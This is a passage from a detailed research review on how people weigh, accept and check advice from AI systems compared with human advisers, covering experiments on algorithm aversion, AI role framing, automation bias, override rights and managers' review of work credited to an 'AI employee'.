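The small gap between low and neutral quality suggests that people treat an adviser they know little about almost as cautiously as one they expect to be poor. This matters for research on AI because an experimenter who calls the human adviser "another participant" has chosen a weak competitor, and an algorithm can beat it even if people have little confidence in the algorithm.

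However, people do not always recognise a good source from its description. The meta-analysis treats an average of several people's estimates as a sign of high quality, but Logg and colleagues' participants moved only 30 per cent of the way towards such an average.

### Does perceived competence explain the reversal?

Hou and Jung argue that the descriptions worked by changing "expert power", the influence someone has because others think they are more knowledgeable or competent. The competence ratings, which measured this, reversed along with the WOA. In Experiment 1, the AI averaged 15.4 and the human 12.4. In Experiment 2, the experts averaged 16.6 and the algorithm 13.2.

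Hou and Jung then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a label's effect passes through a belief. In Experiment 1, the AI label raised expert power by 3.0 points. With the label held constant, each extra point of expert power was associated with 0.037 more WOA. Multiplying the two gives 0.11, nearly all of the 0.12 difference in WOA between the AI and human labels. In Experiment 2, the same calculation gives 3.38 × 0.030, or about 0.10 of the 0.13 difference. The remaining effect of the label was not statistically significant in either experiment, so they describe the label's effect as fully mediated by expert power.

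Only part of this calculation rests on an experiment. Hou and Jung controlled the labels, so they can say the labels changed the ratings, but they did not control how competent each participant thought an adviser was. Participants also gave their ratings after responding to the advice. Someone who followed the AI for another reason, such as curiosity, might then have rated it as competent to make sense of their behaviour. Or agreeable people might both follow advice and give generous ratings.

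The labels also changed ratings of other kinds of influence, including how legitimate the adviser's position seemed and how much useful information it had. Unlike expert power, none of these fully accounted for the effect. Still, participants may have been reporting a general impression of the adviser more than a precise judgment of its competence.

"Fully mediated" is also stronger than the data support. In Experiment 1, the leftover effect was 0.016 (p = 0.69), which implies a standard error of about 0.04. A leftover effect of 0.05, more than 40% of the total effect, is still compatible with the data.

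Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) make a more cautious claim about the same kind of evidence in *Trustworthy FinAInce*, a study of financial advice. They asked 285 US adults to rate advice on problems such as credit card debt and emergency savings. Ratings of the advice's quality, source and trustworthiness, together with features of the experiment, accounted for 83 per cent of the variation in how comfortable people said they would be following it. But people who answer these questions in quick succession tend to give similar answers, so the researchers treat the links as associations and do not claim that one rating caused another.

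Experiments that change competence directly are better evidence. *The Role of Expectations and Explicit Accuracy Information* compared advice from human experts, algorithms and "human-in-the-loop" systems, which combine the two. When participants were told how accurate each source was, they relied more on the more accurate sources, whatever their type. This supports the idea that people respond to competence. However, participants expected the combined systems to be the most accurate but did not give those systems' advice more weight, so believing that an adviser is better does not always lead people to follow it more.

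### What exactly are people comparing?

Experiments on trust in AI also differ in the choice they give people. Jussupow, Benbasat and Heinzl (2024), in *An integrative perspective on algorithm aversion and appreciation in decision-making*, distinguish four "decision configurations", based on whether people evaluate algorithms, human advisers, their own judgments or combinations of these. They define algorithm aversion as a preference for humans over algorithms, but the human can be either an adviser or the participant.

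Dietvorst and colleagues mostly tested whether people would rather rely on a model or on themselves. Logg and colleagues also asked people to choose between an algorithm and another participant. In a judge-advisor experiment, participants combine an adviser's answer with their own, so WOA depends on how much they trust themselves as well as the adviser.

Someone with a fixed opinion of an AI could appear to trust it in some of these experiments and distrust it in others. Suppose Maria thinks her own forecasts typically miss by 8 points, an AI's by 10, a stranger's by 15 and an expert's by 5. She would choose the AI over the stranger, but herself or the expert over the AI. If the AI only advised her, she should still move her forecast towards its answer. If the errors are independent and we treat the typical misses as standard deviations, the best weight on the AI's advice is 8²/(8² + 10²),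 or 0.39. The best weight is 0.22 for the stranger's advice and 0.72 for the expert's.

Researchers could report that Maria appreciates AI or that she is averse to it, even though her opinion of the AI never changed. The answer to "Do people trust AI?" depends on what the AI is compared with and what decision people are making.

Maria's choices are also reasonable given what she believes. Jussupow and colleagues' 2020 review treats aversion as a biased assessment, which is narrower than a preference for humans. Choosing a doctor over "a computer program" of unknown quality doesn't show bias, because a researcher would need evidence that people rate an AI lower than their information about its performance justifies.

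The way the decision was set up might also explain a failed attempt to reproduce aversion. In *Algorithm Appreciation Rather than Aversion in Judge-Advisor-Systems*, Darrah, Cheung and colleagues showed participants that an algorithm was good but imperfect, the condition under which Dietvorst and colleagues had found aversion. In two preregistered studies, participants still gave the same advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm. Dietvorst and colleagues had asked people whether a model should replace their judgment, whereas these participants could use some of the advice and still decide the answer themselves. Darrah and colleagues also found that advice labelled as a combination of human and algorithm got no more weight than advice from the algorithm alone.

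### Competence and role are still mixed together

None of these experiments shows that an AI's framed role changes how much people defer to it when they think it is equally competent in each role. Calling an adviser an expert changes its role, but also tells people that it knows more. Many other role descriptions also suggest how competent the adviser is. For example, an "AI employee" with six months' service may sound more capable than a tool someone has just started using.

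People can judge two advisers differently even when both are described in the same words. In Hou and Jung's third experiment, the AI and the Mechanical Turk worker were both described as having "scored higher than most of the participants", but people rated the AI as more competent and followed its advice more. Hou and Jung point out that the same words can mean different things when applied to people and machines. For example, a group of experts sounds more impressive than one expert, but a group of algorithms may not sound much more impressive than one.

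People can compare two sources more fairly when they are told the expected performance of both. Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025), in *Beyond algorithm aversion*, asked 211 UK adults to imagine investing a tenth of their monthly income through either an algorithm or a human expert. The descriptions gave each an expected return of 3 or 21 per cent and said whether it would invest automatically or wait for the participant's approval. Participants marked their choice on a scale from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm).

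The average was 3.75, not clearly different from the midpoint of 4. When the promised return was 21 per cent for the algorithm and 3 per cent for the expert, the average rose to 6.20. When the returns were reversed, it fell to 1.78. When both returns were the same, people leaned slightly towards the expert, with averages of 3.38 at the low return and 3.64 at the high one. People may therefore still slightly prefer humans when performance is equal, but the promised return had a much larger effect.

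Schaap and colleagues also found that people preferred an agent, human or algorithmic, that left them the final say. Average preference shifted by about half a point for the algorithm and two-thirds of a point for the expert. The study varied control independently of returns, so this is a hint that authority matters apart from expected performance. But participants were choosing which agent to use for an imaginary investment, and a person can prefer an AI that asks for approval without checking its advice any more carefully.

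With a language model, people can also judge competence from the text. Kapadia and colleagues kept the facts, figures and recommendation in each piece of financial advice the same but wrote it in three styles: a neutral AI style, a professional planner's style and the chatty style of an online forum. They showed the advice with the correct source label, a wrong one or none. The "Expert" label raised ratings of the source's knowledge by 0.23 standard deviations compared with no label, while the AI label made no detectable difference. The planner's style improved ratings of the message by 0.33 standard deviations compared with the AI style, regardless of the label.

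In an analysis of the same participants, *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha, 2026) found that text in the AI style scored about half a standard deviation higher for overall quality with the Expert label than with no label. The comparison was exploratory, and the study measured opinions of the advice, not whether people acted on it. Still, the result suggests that a company could make a model's advice look better by presenting it as an expert's.

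To isolate the effect of a role, researchers would need to give every group the same advice and the same information about the AI's accuracy, and change only what they call it, such as an adviser or a teammate. They would also need to have participants rate the AI's competence before seeing any advice, so that following the advice could not influence the ratings. If the ratings matched across groups and one group still deferred more, perceived competence would be an unlikely explanation. If the role changed the ratings too, it could still affect decisions, but the experiment could not show that it did so other than by making the AI seem more competent.

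## Does it matter whether the AI analyses, recommends or decides?

Changing what an AI does can affect people's judgment even if its name stays the same. For example, when a bank officer is considering a loan application, an AI could set out the evidence on both sides, argue against the officer's first view, or recommend approval. It could also fill in "approve" on the form and let the officer change it, or approve the loan itself.

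Only the last of these takes away the officer's right to decide. The others differ in how much work the officer must do to reach a different answer. The officer has to form a judgment when shown only evidence, but can accept a completed form by doing nothing. Researchers have tested these steps in separate experiments with different tasks, so their results do not fit on a single scale.

### Evidence, criticism or a recommendation

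*Beyond Recommender* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compares three ways an AI can help with the same decision. The 140 participants sorted 20 short news items into business, entertainment or politics. For each item, they chose a category, saw the AI's contribution, and then made a final choice.

The "recommender" named the category that the AI rated most likely and highlighted the words that counted for and against it. The "analyser" highlighted the words for and against every category and marked two categories as plausible, but recommended neither. The "devil's advocate" showed only the words that counted against the participant's choice and suggested another category, even when the AI's prediction matched that choice.

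Some participants worked with an AI that was right on 90 per cent of the items, and others with one that was right on 65 per cent. People in a pilot study got about 80 per cent right by themselves, so the more accurate AI was better than a typical participant and the other was worse. Participants read their AI's accuracy before they started, so everyone with the same AI had the same information about its competence, whichever role it played.

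Ma and colleagues measured over-reliance as the share of the AI's wrong answers where the participant's final answer was also wrong. They measured under-reliance as the share of the AI's right answers where the participant's final answer was wrong.

| | AI right 90 per cent of the time | AI right 65 per cent of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | Highest with the recommender | Highest with the analyser, but clearly higher only than with the devil's advocate |
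| Over-reliance | Lower with the devil's advocate than with the analyser | Higher with the recommender than with the other two |
| Under-reliance | Lowest with the recommender | Highest with the devil's advocate |

At both levels of AI accuracy, people agreed with the AI and switched to its answer most often when it made a recommendation. Whether this helped depended on how accurate the AI was. Always copying the better AI would raise a typical participant's accuracy from 80 per cent to 90, while always copying the weaker AI would lower it to 65.

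Ma and colleagues suggest that the analyser may be preferable when the AI is weak. Their evidence is thin, because the analyser's lead in accuracy over the recommender was not statistically significant and each group had only a little over 20 people. The result for over-reliance is stronger at 65 per cent accuracy, where the AI made seven mistakes, than at 90 per cent, where it made two. The over-reliance measure also counts mistakes that participants would have made without help, because it includes people who start with a wrong answer and keep it when the AI is also wrong.

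Participants were also reluctant to keep using the devil's advocate, at either level of accuracy. An AI that always objects will do so whether people are right or wrong, so the objection itself gives them no information and they have to judge the evidence it presents.

One of the paper's proposals is that the AI should recommend an answer when it is confident and only analyse the options when it is not. This would work only if the AI's confidence tracked its accuracy. Users might also learn that a missing recommendation means the AI is unsure, which would be useful to know.

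Changing a language model's role can also change its answers. Ma and colleagues used text classifiers, whose predictions stayed the same in every role, but Chappidi and colleagues tested language models on clinical cases and found that different working arrangements could influence the models' outputs. If people did better with a language model as critic than as recommender, this might be because the critic gave better information.

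### How accuracy can hide a change in judgment

Two people can be right equally often and still make different mistakes. Suppose Ana and Ben each check 200 files for a suspect's fingerprints, and 100 of the files contain a match. Ana finds 70 of the matches and wrongly flags 10 of the other files. Ben finds 90 matches and wrongly flags 30. Each of them gets 160 files right, but Ben needs less evidence to call a match.

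Signal detection theory separates a person's ability to tell the two kinds of file apart from their readiness to say yes. It uses the hit rate H, which is the share of real matches that the person finds, and the false alarm rate F, which is the share of other files that the person wrongly flags. Sensitivity (d′) measures the ability, and the criterion (c) measures the threshold for saying yes:

d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

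c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. For example, Z(0.9) is 1.28, Z(0.5) is 0 and Z(0.1) is −1.28. A positive c means the person leans towards saying no, and a negative c means they lean towards yes.

| | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c | Files right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.70 | 0.10 | 1.8 | 0.38 | 160 of 200 |
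| Ben | 0.90 | 0.30 | 1.8 | −0.38 | 160 of 200 |

The difference matters more when matches are rare. If only 10 of 1,000 files contained a match, Ana would find 7 and wrongly flag 99, while Ben would find 9 and wrongly flag 297.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, used these measures to test whether an AI's recommendations change people's threshold. Their 290 UK participants judged whether a particular theme was present in sets of 16 words. The words came from puzzles with deliberately misleading clues. All participants except a control group had help from prepared GPT-4 outputs, which were right 70 per cent of the time.

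Three groups saw a yes-or-no recommendation. The first saw nothing else, the second also saw an explanation with signs of the AI's uncertainty, and the third could also explore other interpretations. A fourth group had a "hypothesis-driven" aid, which let them explore the evidence and its uncertainty but made no recommendation.

The groups did not differ detectably in accuracy or sensitivity, but they did differ in their criterion. Compared with the control group, the criterion was 0.19 lower with a plain recommendation, 0.21 lower with a recommendation and the exploration tool, and 0.34 lower with a recommendation and an explanation. With the hypothesis-driven aid it was only 0.09 lower, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants using that aid also took longer, averaging 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for those who saw only a recommendation.

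A lower threshold is not always worse, although Benk and Miller call the shift a "hidden bias". The control group was very reluctant to say that a theme was present, with a criterion of about 1.16. If the two answers were equally common and the two kinds of mistake equally serious, the best criterion would be 0, so the recommendations moved people slightly in the right direction. The same shift would be harmful in a task where a false yes meant accusing an innocent person.

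The advantage of the hypothesis-driven aid is also uncertain. The criterion was only 0.10 higher with this aid than with a plain recommendation, and with reported standard errors of about 0.06, that gap could be chance. The 0.25 gap between the aid and the explained recommendation is less likely to be chance, and it suggests that adding an explanation may not protect people's own standard of evidence.

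Benk and Miller also report that experts were as susceptible as novices. Their "experts" were members of the public who knew more about the task, so the result may not apply to forensic analysts or other professionals.

### When the AI has the final say

*People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reports nine studies of how people feel about machines making life-and-death decisions. In most of them, participants read about either a human or a machine and rated from 1 to 5 how acceptable it was for that decider to make the choice. For driving decisions that could kill someone, the average rating was 4.33 for a human driver and 2.80 for a computer program.

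Expecting machines to decide badly was only part of why people objected to them. In one study, a doctor or a computer system called HealthComp chose risky surgery for an injured child, who died. Participants rated the doctor 2.81 on average and HealthComp 1.91. In a similar study in which the child recovered fully, the averages were 3.43 for the doctor and 2.71 for HealthComp.

In their seventh study, Bigman and Gray changed the machine's authority by asking 100 people whether HealthComp, a doctor, or a doctor with advice from HealthComp should decide about the surgery. Most wanted the machine to advise the doctor. 64 people chose this option, while 32 chose the doctor alone and only 4 chose HealthComp alone. Bigman and Gray advise caution about this study, which was smaller than the others.

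People may still resist an AI that only gives advice. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* describes four studies by Myers and Everett (2025) with 2,604 participants. Participants were wary of AI systems designed to give moral advice, especially advice based on utilitarian reasoning, which aims for the best overall outcome even if it harms someone.

In Bigman and Gray's ninth study, only 7 per cent of participants chose HealthComp over the doctor when the two were said to be equally successful, but 72 per cent chose it when its stated success rate was 95 per cent and the doctor's was 75 per cent.

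This reversal disappeared when each person judged only one decider. In a second version of the study, participants rated either the doctor or HealthComp, with a success rate of 75 or 95 per cent, and read that doctors average 75 per cent. The success rate made no detectable difference to how acceptable they found either decider. HealthComp with a 95 per cent success rate averaged 2.63, while the doctor with a 75 per cent rate averaged 2.94, a gap just short of statistical significance.

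The questions also differed between the two versions. Someone might choose the machine because it would save more children, yet still feel uneasy about a machine making the decision. The situation of a patient whose hospital has already installed such a system is closer to the second version, because they may never see the alternative.

Bigman and Gray attribute the aversion partly to the belief that machines lack a mind. Participants thought that machines were less able to think and much less able to feel, and these ratings statistically accounted for much of the difference in acceptance. But when they gave HealthComp an expressive voice and had it describe its emotions, participants thought it was somewhat more able to feel but no more acceptable as a decider. Bigman and Gray suggest that a machine with emotions may seem unsettling, which could have cancelled out any benefit.

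### Losing control or disliking machines?

A machine that decides differs from a human adviser both in being a machine and in taking away the user's final say. *The ABC of algorithmic aversion* (Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen, 2023) separated these differences in three experiments with 1,192 UK participants, who imagined either an algorithm or a human expert investing their money or choosing someone for them to date.

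The researchers also varied the benefit and the user's control. The promised return on the investment was 2 or 20 per cent, and the promised match with the date was 57 or 92 per cent. Some participants could accept or refuse the choice, while others read that it would take effect automatically. Participants then rated their acceptance of the decision and of the decision-maker from 1 to 7. These two ratings gave six tests of each factor across the three experiments.

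Keeping the final say clearly raised acceptance in all six tests, by 0.6 to 0.9 points. The promised benefit made a clear difference in five. Whether a human or an algorithm decided mattered in only two, where people favoured the human by 0.4 to 0.5 points. People therefore minded losing the final say more than having a machine involved.

However, people's dislike of machines may depend partly on how much control they have. In the second experiment, people accepted the human decision-maker more than the algorithm when they had no control, but not when they had the final say. The published averages for the other two experiments suggest the same pattern.

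| Experiment | Human's lead when the decision is automatic | Human's lead when the user has the final say |
|---|---|---|
| Investment, 399 people | 0.38 | −0.11 |
| Investment repeated, 396 people | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| Dating, 397 people | 0.64 | 0.15 |

This suggests that apparent aversion to algorithms may largely be aversion to algorithms that people can't refuse. The evidence is tentative because the pattern was statistically clear only in the second experiment and appeared only in ratings of the decision-maker. When participants rated the decision itself, losing control mattered about as much with a human as with an algorithm.

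*Beyond algorithm aversion* reports three follow-up experiments. In the first, the investment was imaginary and control had only a small effect. In the second, 210 people had a real £1 to invest. The promised return still had a large effect on their preference, but control had no detectable effect. The abstract gives a total of 841 participants, but the three samples in the paper add up to 631.

Control mattered much more in the third experiment, where 210 people imagined using a dating service. On the same seven-point scale, where higher scores favour the algorithm, the average was 5.55 when only the algorithm left them the final say and 2.22 when only the human did. When both offered the same control, the average was about 3.1, a slight preference for the human.

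A general dislike of machines probably doesn't explain these results, because people readily chose the algorithm when it left them in charge. The results also show that people value control more in some situations than in others. Participants in the investment experiment had little to lose, since the researchers had given them the £1, and a profit is easy to judge. A date is more personal, and people may think that however accurate an algorithm is, it can't replace their own choice.

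Personal control can't explain all of Bigman and Gray's results. In their surgery scenario, people still preferred the doctor to the machine, even though neither the child nor the parents would make the decision in either case. They may want some human to be in control and able to answer for the outcome, even if it isn't them. The belief that machines lack a mind would also explain this preference.

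### Consulting, drafting and acting

People are less willing to use the same AI when it is given more authority. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, 121 participants saw how three AI advisers responded to everyday dilemmas. They then chose which adviser, if any, they would consult about a new task, allow to draft a message for their review, or allow to act for them.

Participants chose no adviser in 12 per cent of decisions about consulting, 27 per cent of those about drafting and 38 per cent of those about acting. The questions about consulting and acting covered the same six tasks, including making an apology and screening job candidates, so the difference of 26 percentage points is good evidence that authority mattered. The questions about drafting covered different situations, so it is less certain that drafting falls between the two. Participants refused to let an AI act about as often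 in tasks that mainly concerned their own relationships (37 per cent) as in tasks that affected others (40 per cent).

The kind of AI that people preferred also changed. When choosing whom to ask about a dilemma, participants most often picked an adviser that reasoned from the participant's own values but recommended the opposite of what those values favoured. They no longer preferred this adviser for the new tasks. People may welcome disagreement from an adviser because they can ignore it, but not from an AI that would carry out its own decision. The study does not establish this, because participants saw the advisers' answers to the dilemmas but not to the new tasks.

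People chose one of the AI advisers in 62 per cent of cases even when the role was to act. But the choices were hypothetical, and no AI actually sent an apology or rejected a job candidate. The study could therefore measure whether people would accept an AI in each role, but not how closely they would check its work.

### Do people check an AI they have accepted?

Accepting an AI is different from deferring to it, much as trust is different from reliance. A nurse might object to her hospital using an AI to rank patients by urgency but still follow its rankings because overriding each one takes time.

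The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on AI risks, describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed data labels suggested by an AI and could change them. Participants were less likely to correct the AI's errors when a correction took extra effort. People with more favourable attitudes to AI also corrected fewer errors.

The result for effort is stronger than the result for attitudes, because the researchers controlled how much work a correction took. They did not control people's attitudes, which may be correlated with other differences between them. However, *Bias in the Loop* (2025), the paper on the experiment, notes that about half of the participants answered the attitude questions a week before the task, so doing the task could not have affected their answers.

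A completed form makes agreement the easiest option, even for someone who is free to disagree. *Bias in the Loop* recommends making the work the same whichever label the AI suggests. For example, a company could ask reviewers to mark the evidence for their answer whether they accept or reject a suggestion. That would remove the reward for agreeing, but it would also use up some of the time the AI was meant to save.

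People who do such tasks for small payments may be less careful than professionals. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compares studies that did and did not find automation bias. Five of the studies that found it used Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, who had no stake in the tasks. Three studies of experts doing realistic tasks found much weaker evidence, and four others found none. Experts may check the AI's work more carefully because they care about the result, but they may also find its mistakes easier to spot.

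### Military cadets and the public

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested automation bias in people training for a job where mistakes can kill. They compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all of whom were 25 or younger and had attended university.

Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. They then saw advice from a team member, described as either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether the adviser had been extensively tested or was still being tested.

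Cadets followed wrong AI advice about half as often as the public. On the easier rounds where the AI was wrong, the predicted rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, after adjusting for factors such as age and knowledge of AI. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the difference, but acknowledge that they can't prove it.

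Skill is another possible explanation. In the practice rounds, cadets identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly and the public 52 per cent, which is close to guessing. A person who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds give only a rough measure of ability. The public also took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, so the cadets had had more chance to use AI and see its mistakes.

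Labelling the adviser an AI or a human analyst made little difference. Cadets changed their answers 6.5 per cent of the time when the adviser was labelled an AI and 6.1 per cent when it was labelled a human analyst. For the public, the figures were 12.1 and 11.1 per cent. Information about testing mattered more to the cadets, who changed their answers almost twice as often when told the adviser had been tested extensively. The public responded about equally to tested and less tested advisers.

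Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which they describe as algorithm aversion. This figure probably includes many cadets who were not averse to the AI. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and 44 per cent of rounds came with AI advice, which gives about 519 easier rounds with advice. The analysis covers 516, so it seems to include rounds where the cadet and the AI agreed from the start. A cadet who gave the right answer, saw the AI agree and kept that answer would count as having rejected correct advice.

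### The right to override an AI

Laws on AI often rely on a human who can step in. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse the system's output.

The experiments suggest that letting people override an AI can make them more willing to accept it without ensuring that they use the override. Schaap and colleagues' participants were more willing to accept an algorithm when they could refuse its decision. But participants in the annotation experiment could reject the AI's suggestions, and did so less often when rejecting them took more work. A company that adds an override button might therefore win over its staff and customers without catching many more mistakes.

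A better test of oversight would count both the planted errors that overseers miss and the correct decisions they reverse, much as Wiles and colleagues scored managers' reviews. It would still not measure the influence of an AI that ranks or drafts what overseers see.

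## Do people check an AI's work less when it is called a teammate or an employee?

Wiles and colleagues found that calling an AI an employee made no detectable difference, on average, to how well managers checked its work. Managers checked less well with the "AI employee" label only when their firms already listed AI agents on an organisational chart. More of these managers also asked for a second reviewer.

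### Three descriptions of the same drafts

Wiles and colleagues recruited managers, directors and executives in human resources (HR) and finance. All worked in the private sector and reviewed documents like those in the experiment at least every three months. Of the 1,261 people who took a first survey, 857 came back for the experiment. The researchers dropped 44 who failed an attention check, which left 813.

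Each manager had 20 minutes to review five documents with planted errors. HR managers reviewed job descriptions and finance managers reviewed budgets. Finance managers read one of three accounts of where the drafts came from:

| | AI tool | AI employee | Human employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who drafted the documents | The manager, using "an AI tool" | "ALEX-3, your AI employee" | "Alex, your employee" |
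| Time in use or in the job | "Recently started using" | Six months | Six months |
| Place in the firm | None mentioned | Direct report, on the organisational chart | Direct report, on the organisational chart |
| Comparison with colleagues | None | "Like your other team members" | "Like your other team members" |
| Other background | Works from earlier reports and company guidelines | Generative AI that works from the same material | Recent hire from a similar job elsewhere, using the same material |

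ALEX-3 was therefore both an employee and a team member, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two words. The comparison with Alex, the human employee, helps rule out some of the other differences between ALEX-3 and the tool as explanations, because Alex had the same length of service and the same place on the chart as ALEX-3. If managers checked less carefully whenever an established subordinate had done the work, they should have checked Alex's work less carefully too.

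The main measure was the F1 score, which is high only when a reviewer finds most of the real errors and raises few false alarms:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the documents contain 20 errors and a manager flags 12 passages, 8 of them correctly. The manager's precision is 8/12 (0.67), recall is 8/20 (0.40), and F1 is 0.50.

Only 713 of the 813 managers have a score, because the others submitted no reviewed documents. A manager who flagged nothing would also get no score, which is a weakness because approving everything without a flag is the clearest case of deference. But the share of managers who submitted nothing was about the same under all three labels, so their missing scores probably did not distort the comparison much.

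After the review, managers chose whether to ask for another reviewer. The results below come from the version with stakes, which rewarded managers for necessary requests and penalised them for unnecessary ones. Managers also divided 100 points of responsibility for the documents among themselves, their team, the AI system, the firm's leadership and anyone else.

### No clear effect on average

| Outcome | Average with the tool label, all managers | Effect of the AI employee label, all managers | Effect at firms without AI agents on the chart | Effect at firms with them |
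|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 0.48 | 0.00 | +0.02 | −0.07, from 0.44 |
| Share of errors found (recall) | 0.41 | 0.00 | +0.02 | −0.07, from 0.37 |
| Asked for further review, with stakes | 46% | +2 points | −3 points | +22 points, from 50% |
| Responsibility assigned to self | 59% | −1 point | +1 point | −9 points, from 51% |
| Responsibility assigned to the AI | 14% | +3 points | +2 points | +8 points, from 19% |

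Across all managers, none of the effects in the third column was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. The F1 estimate has a standard error of 0.019 and a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.04 to 0.03, so an average drop of more than 0.04 is unlikely. The human label made no difference to the average F1 score either. Kahn and colleagues found something similar in their aircraft task, where people switched their answers about as often whether the adviser was called an AI or a human analyst.

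A label can fail to have an effect because people did not notice it, so Wiles and colleagues included a framing check that asked managers to identify who had drafted the documents. About 76 per cent of the tool group, 89 per cent of the AI employee group and 74 per cent of the human group answered correctly. The researchers kept everyone in the analysis, which avoids comparing only the attentive members of each group but can make the label's measured effect smaller.

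The dilution was probably modest. In the worst case, every manager in the tool group who got the answer wrong believed that an AI employee had written the drafts. That belief would then be held by 24% of the tool group and 89% of the other group, a difference of 65 percentage points instead of 100, and the experiment would show about two-thirds of the label's true effect. Even then, an average drop of more than about 6 points would be unlikely given the data.

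However, a manager could correctly report that ALEX-3 was an "AI employee" and still think of it as ordinary software. Only about a third of the tool group said they were comfortable having an AI agent on their organisational chart, so many managers may have found the idea strange.

### Managers who already have AI colleagues

In the first survey, 23 per cent of managers said their company lists AI agents on an organisational or workflow chart. If the share was the same among those who finished the experiment, this subgroup had about 190 people, or a little over 60 for each label.

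The AI employee label lowered participants' average F1 score by 0.07, or 16 per cent. They found about 30 of every 100 errors instead of 37. Precision also fell, from 0.70 to about 0.62, so greater selectivity alone doesn't explain the missed errors. Participants still assigned themselves the largest share of responsibility, but that share fell from 51 to about 42 per cent, while the AI's rose from 19 to about 27 per cent.

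The evidence that the label works differently at firms with AI agents on the org chart is stronger for some of these changes than for others. The label's effect on requests for further review differed by 25 points between the two kinds of firm, and the reported standard error implies that a difference this large would arise by chance about 4 times in 1,000. The corresponding figure is about 3 in 100 for F1 and about 6 in 100 for the share of responsibility that managers took themselves. The last of these misses the usual threshold of 5 in 100.

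Managers at these firms responded differently to the human employee. Their F1 score was 0.05 higher with the human label than with the tool label, and their requests for review were 14 points lower, although both estimates are uncertain. Wiles and colleagues also report a comparison that uses the human label as the baseline, but it adds no new evidence. It is the same statistical model as the main analysis written in a different form, so it gives exactly the same gaps between the two kinds of firm.

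The model also assumes that the human label has the same effect at both kinds of firm. But managers at firms with AI agents seem to have done somewhat better with the human label, so a direct comparison of the tool and the AI employee would probably show a drop slightly smaller than 0.07.

The researchers randomly assigned the labels, but not whether a participant's firm lists AI agents. Of the participants whose firms do, 31 per cent worked at companies with over 10,000 staff, compared with 17 per cent of the others. They were also more likely to be managers rather than directors or executives, and more of them used generative AI every week. Any of these differences could explain why the label affected them more. Wiles and colleagues did not find the same pattern when they compared participants by daily AI use, work in the technology industry or company size, but they do not report a similar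 test for seniority.

Dropouts may also have made the groups less comparable. In the final sample, 47 per cent of the AI employee group worked at firms with more than 1,000 employees, compared with 56 per cent of the tool group. The test of company size makes this a less likely explanation, but it can't rule out a combination of smaller differences between the groups.

These managers' own accounts would not have revealed a problem. In the first survey, 66 per cent of managers at firms with AI agents on the organisation chart said they review AI-generated content more thoroughly, compared with 59 per cent of other managers.

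### Was the subgroup planned?

If researchers divide a sample in enough ways, one of the divisions will probably show an effect by chance. With four independent splits and no real differences, the probability that at least one reaches the usual 5 per cent threshold is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19 per cent. The split by the organisational chart question is therefore stronger evidence if Wiles and colleagues chose that question before they saw the results.

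The public record does not show whether the researchers planned a subgroup analysis in advance. They registered the trial on 6 January 2026, three days before the experiment began. *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), the registry entry, lists five kinds of outcome, including error detection and requests for further review, but mentions no subgroup. The detailed analysis plan is not public. The researchers balanced the groups by participants' profession, how often they review others' work and how often they use AI, but not by whether their firm lists AI agents.

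The paper's March 2026 draft, marked as preliminary, calls the split by organisational chart its "primary heterogeneous-effects specification", meaning the main test of whether the effect differs between groups. The draft does not describe this test as preregistered. In a November blog post about a later version, Ragnar Heil (2026) writes that the split was not the preregistered primary one.

Two facts make the subgroup result more credible. Managers answered the question about their firm's chart before they read any label, so the label could not have influenced their answers. The result for further review would also remain significant after a standard correction for four splits, which requires a probability below 1.25 per cent, although the F1 result, at about 3 per cent, would not. The drop in checking is therefore a good reason to run a new experiment with this subgroup specified in advance,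 but it is not yet a firm finding.

The result has changed little between versions of the paper. Dunham (2026), in *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, describes a version from 1 July that still reports a fall of about 16 per cent. The version Heil read, titled "Evidence on Delegation and Accountability", reports 17 per cent and again finds no significant effect on errors across all managers. These are new analyses of the same experiment, so their agreement is not replication.

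### How a subgroup result became a general one

Several accounts leave out the subgroup. Rogelberg's report for Fortune, *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (2026), says that people who reviewed the AI employee's work found fewer errors. *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, a summary by the consulting firm BCG of an article by members of the research team, gives the fall as 18 per cent in "a study of more than 1,200 managers". So does BCG's *How AI "Employees" Reshape Workplace Behavior* (2026). A summary by Kropp, Bedard, Wiles and colleagues says that humanising AI can "reduce review quality" without saying for whom.

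Across all managers in the March draft, the label lowered the F1 score by 0.003, which is less than 1 per cent, although these accounts would lead a reader to conclude that it makes a typical manager miss more errors. The figure of 1,200 is the size of the first survey, not of the group that produced the result.

Other accounts are more careful. Dunham writes that the label barely changed anything for most managers. Krass, in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, an article for the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, says the differences were generally insignificant outside the subgroup. The abstract of Wiles's own talk, in the same initiative's *IDE Lunch Seminar with Emma Wiles* (2026), limits the effect to managers whose firms had put AI on the org chart.

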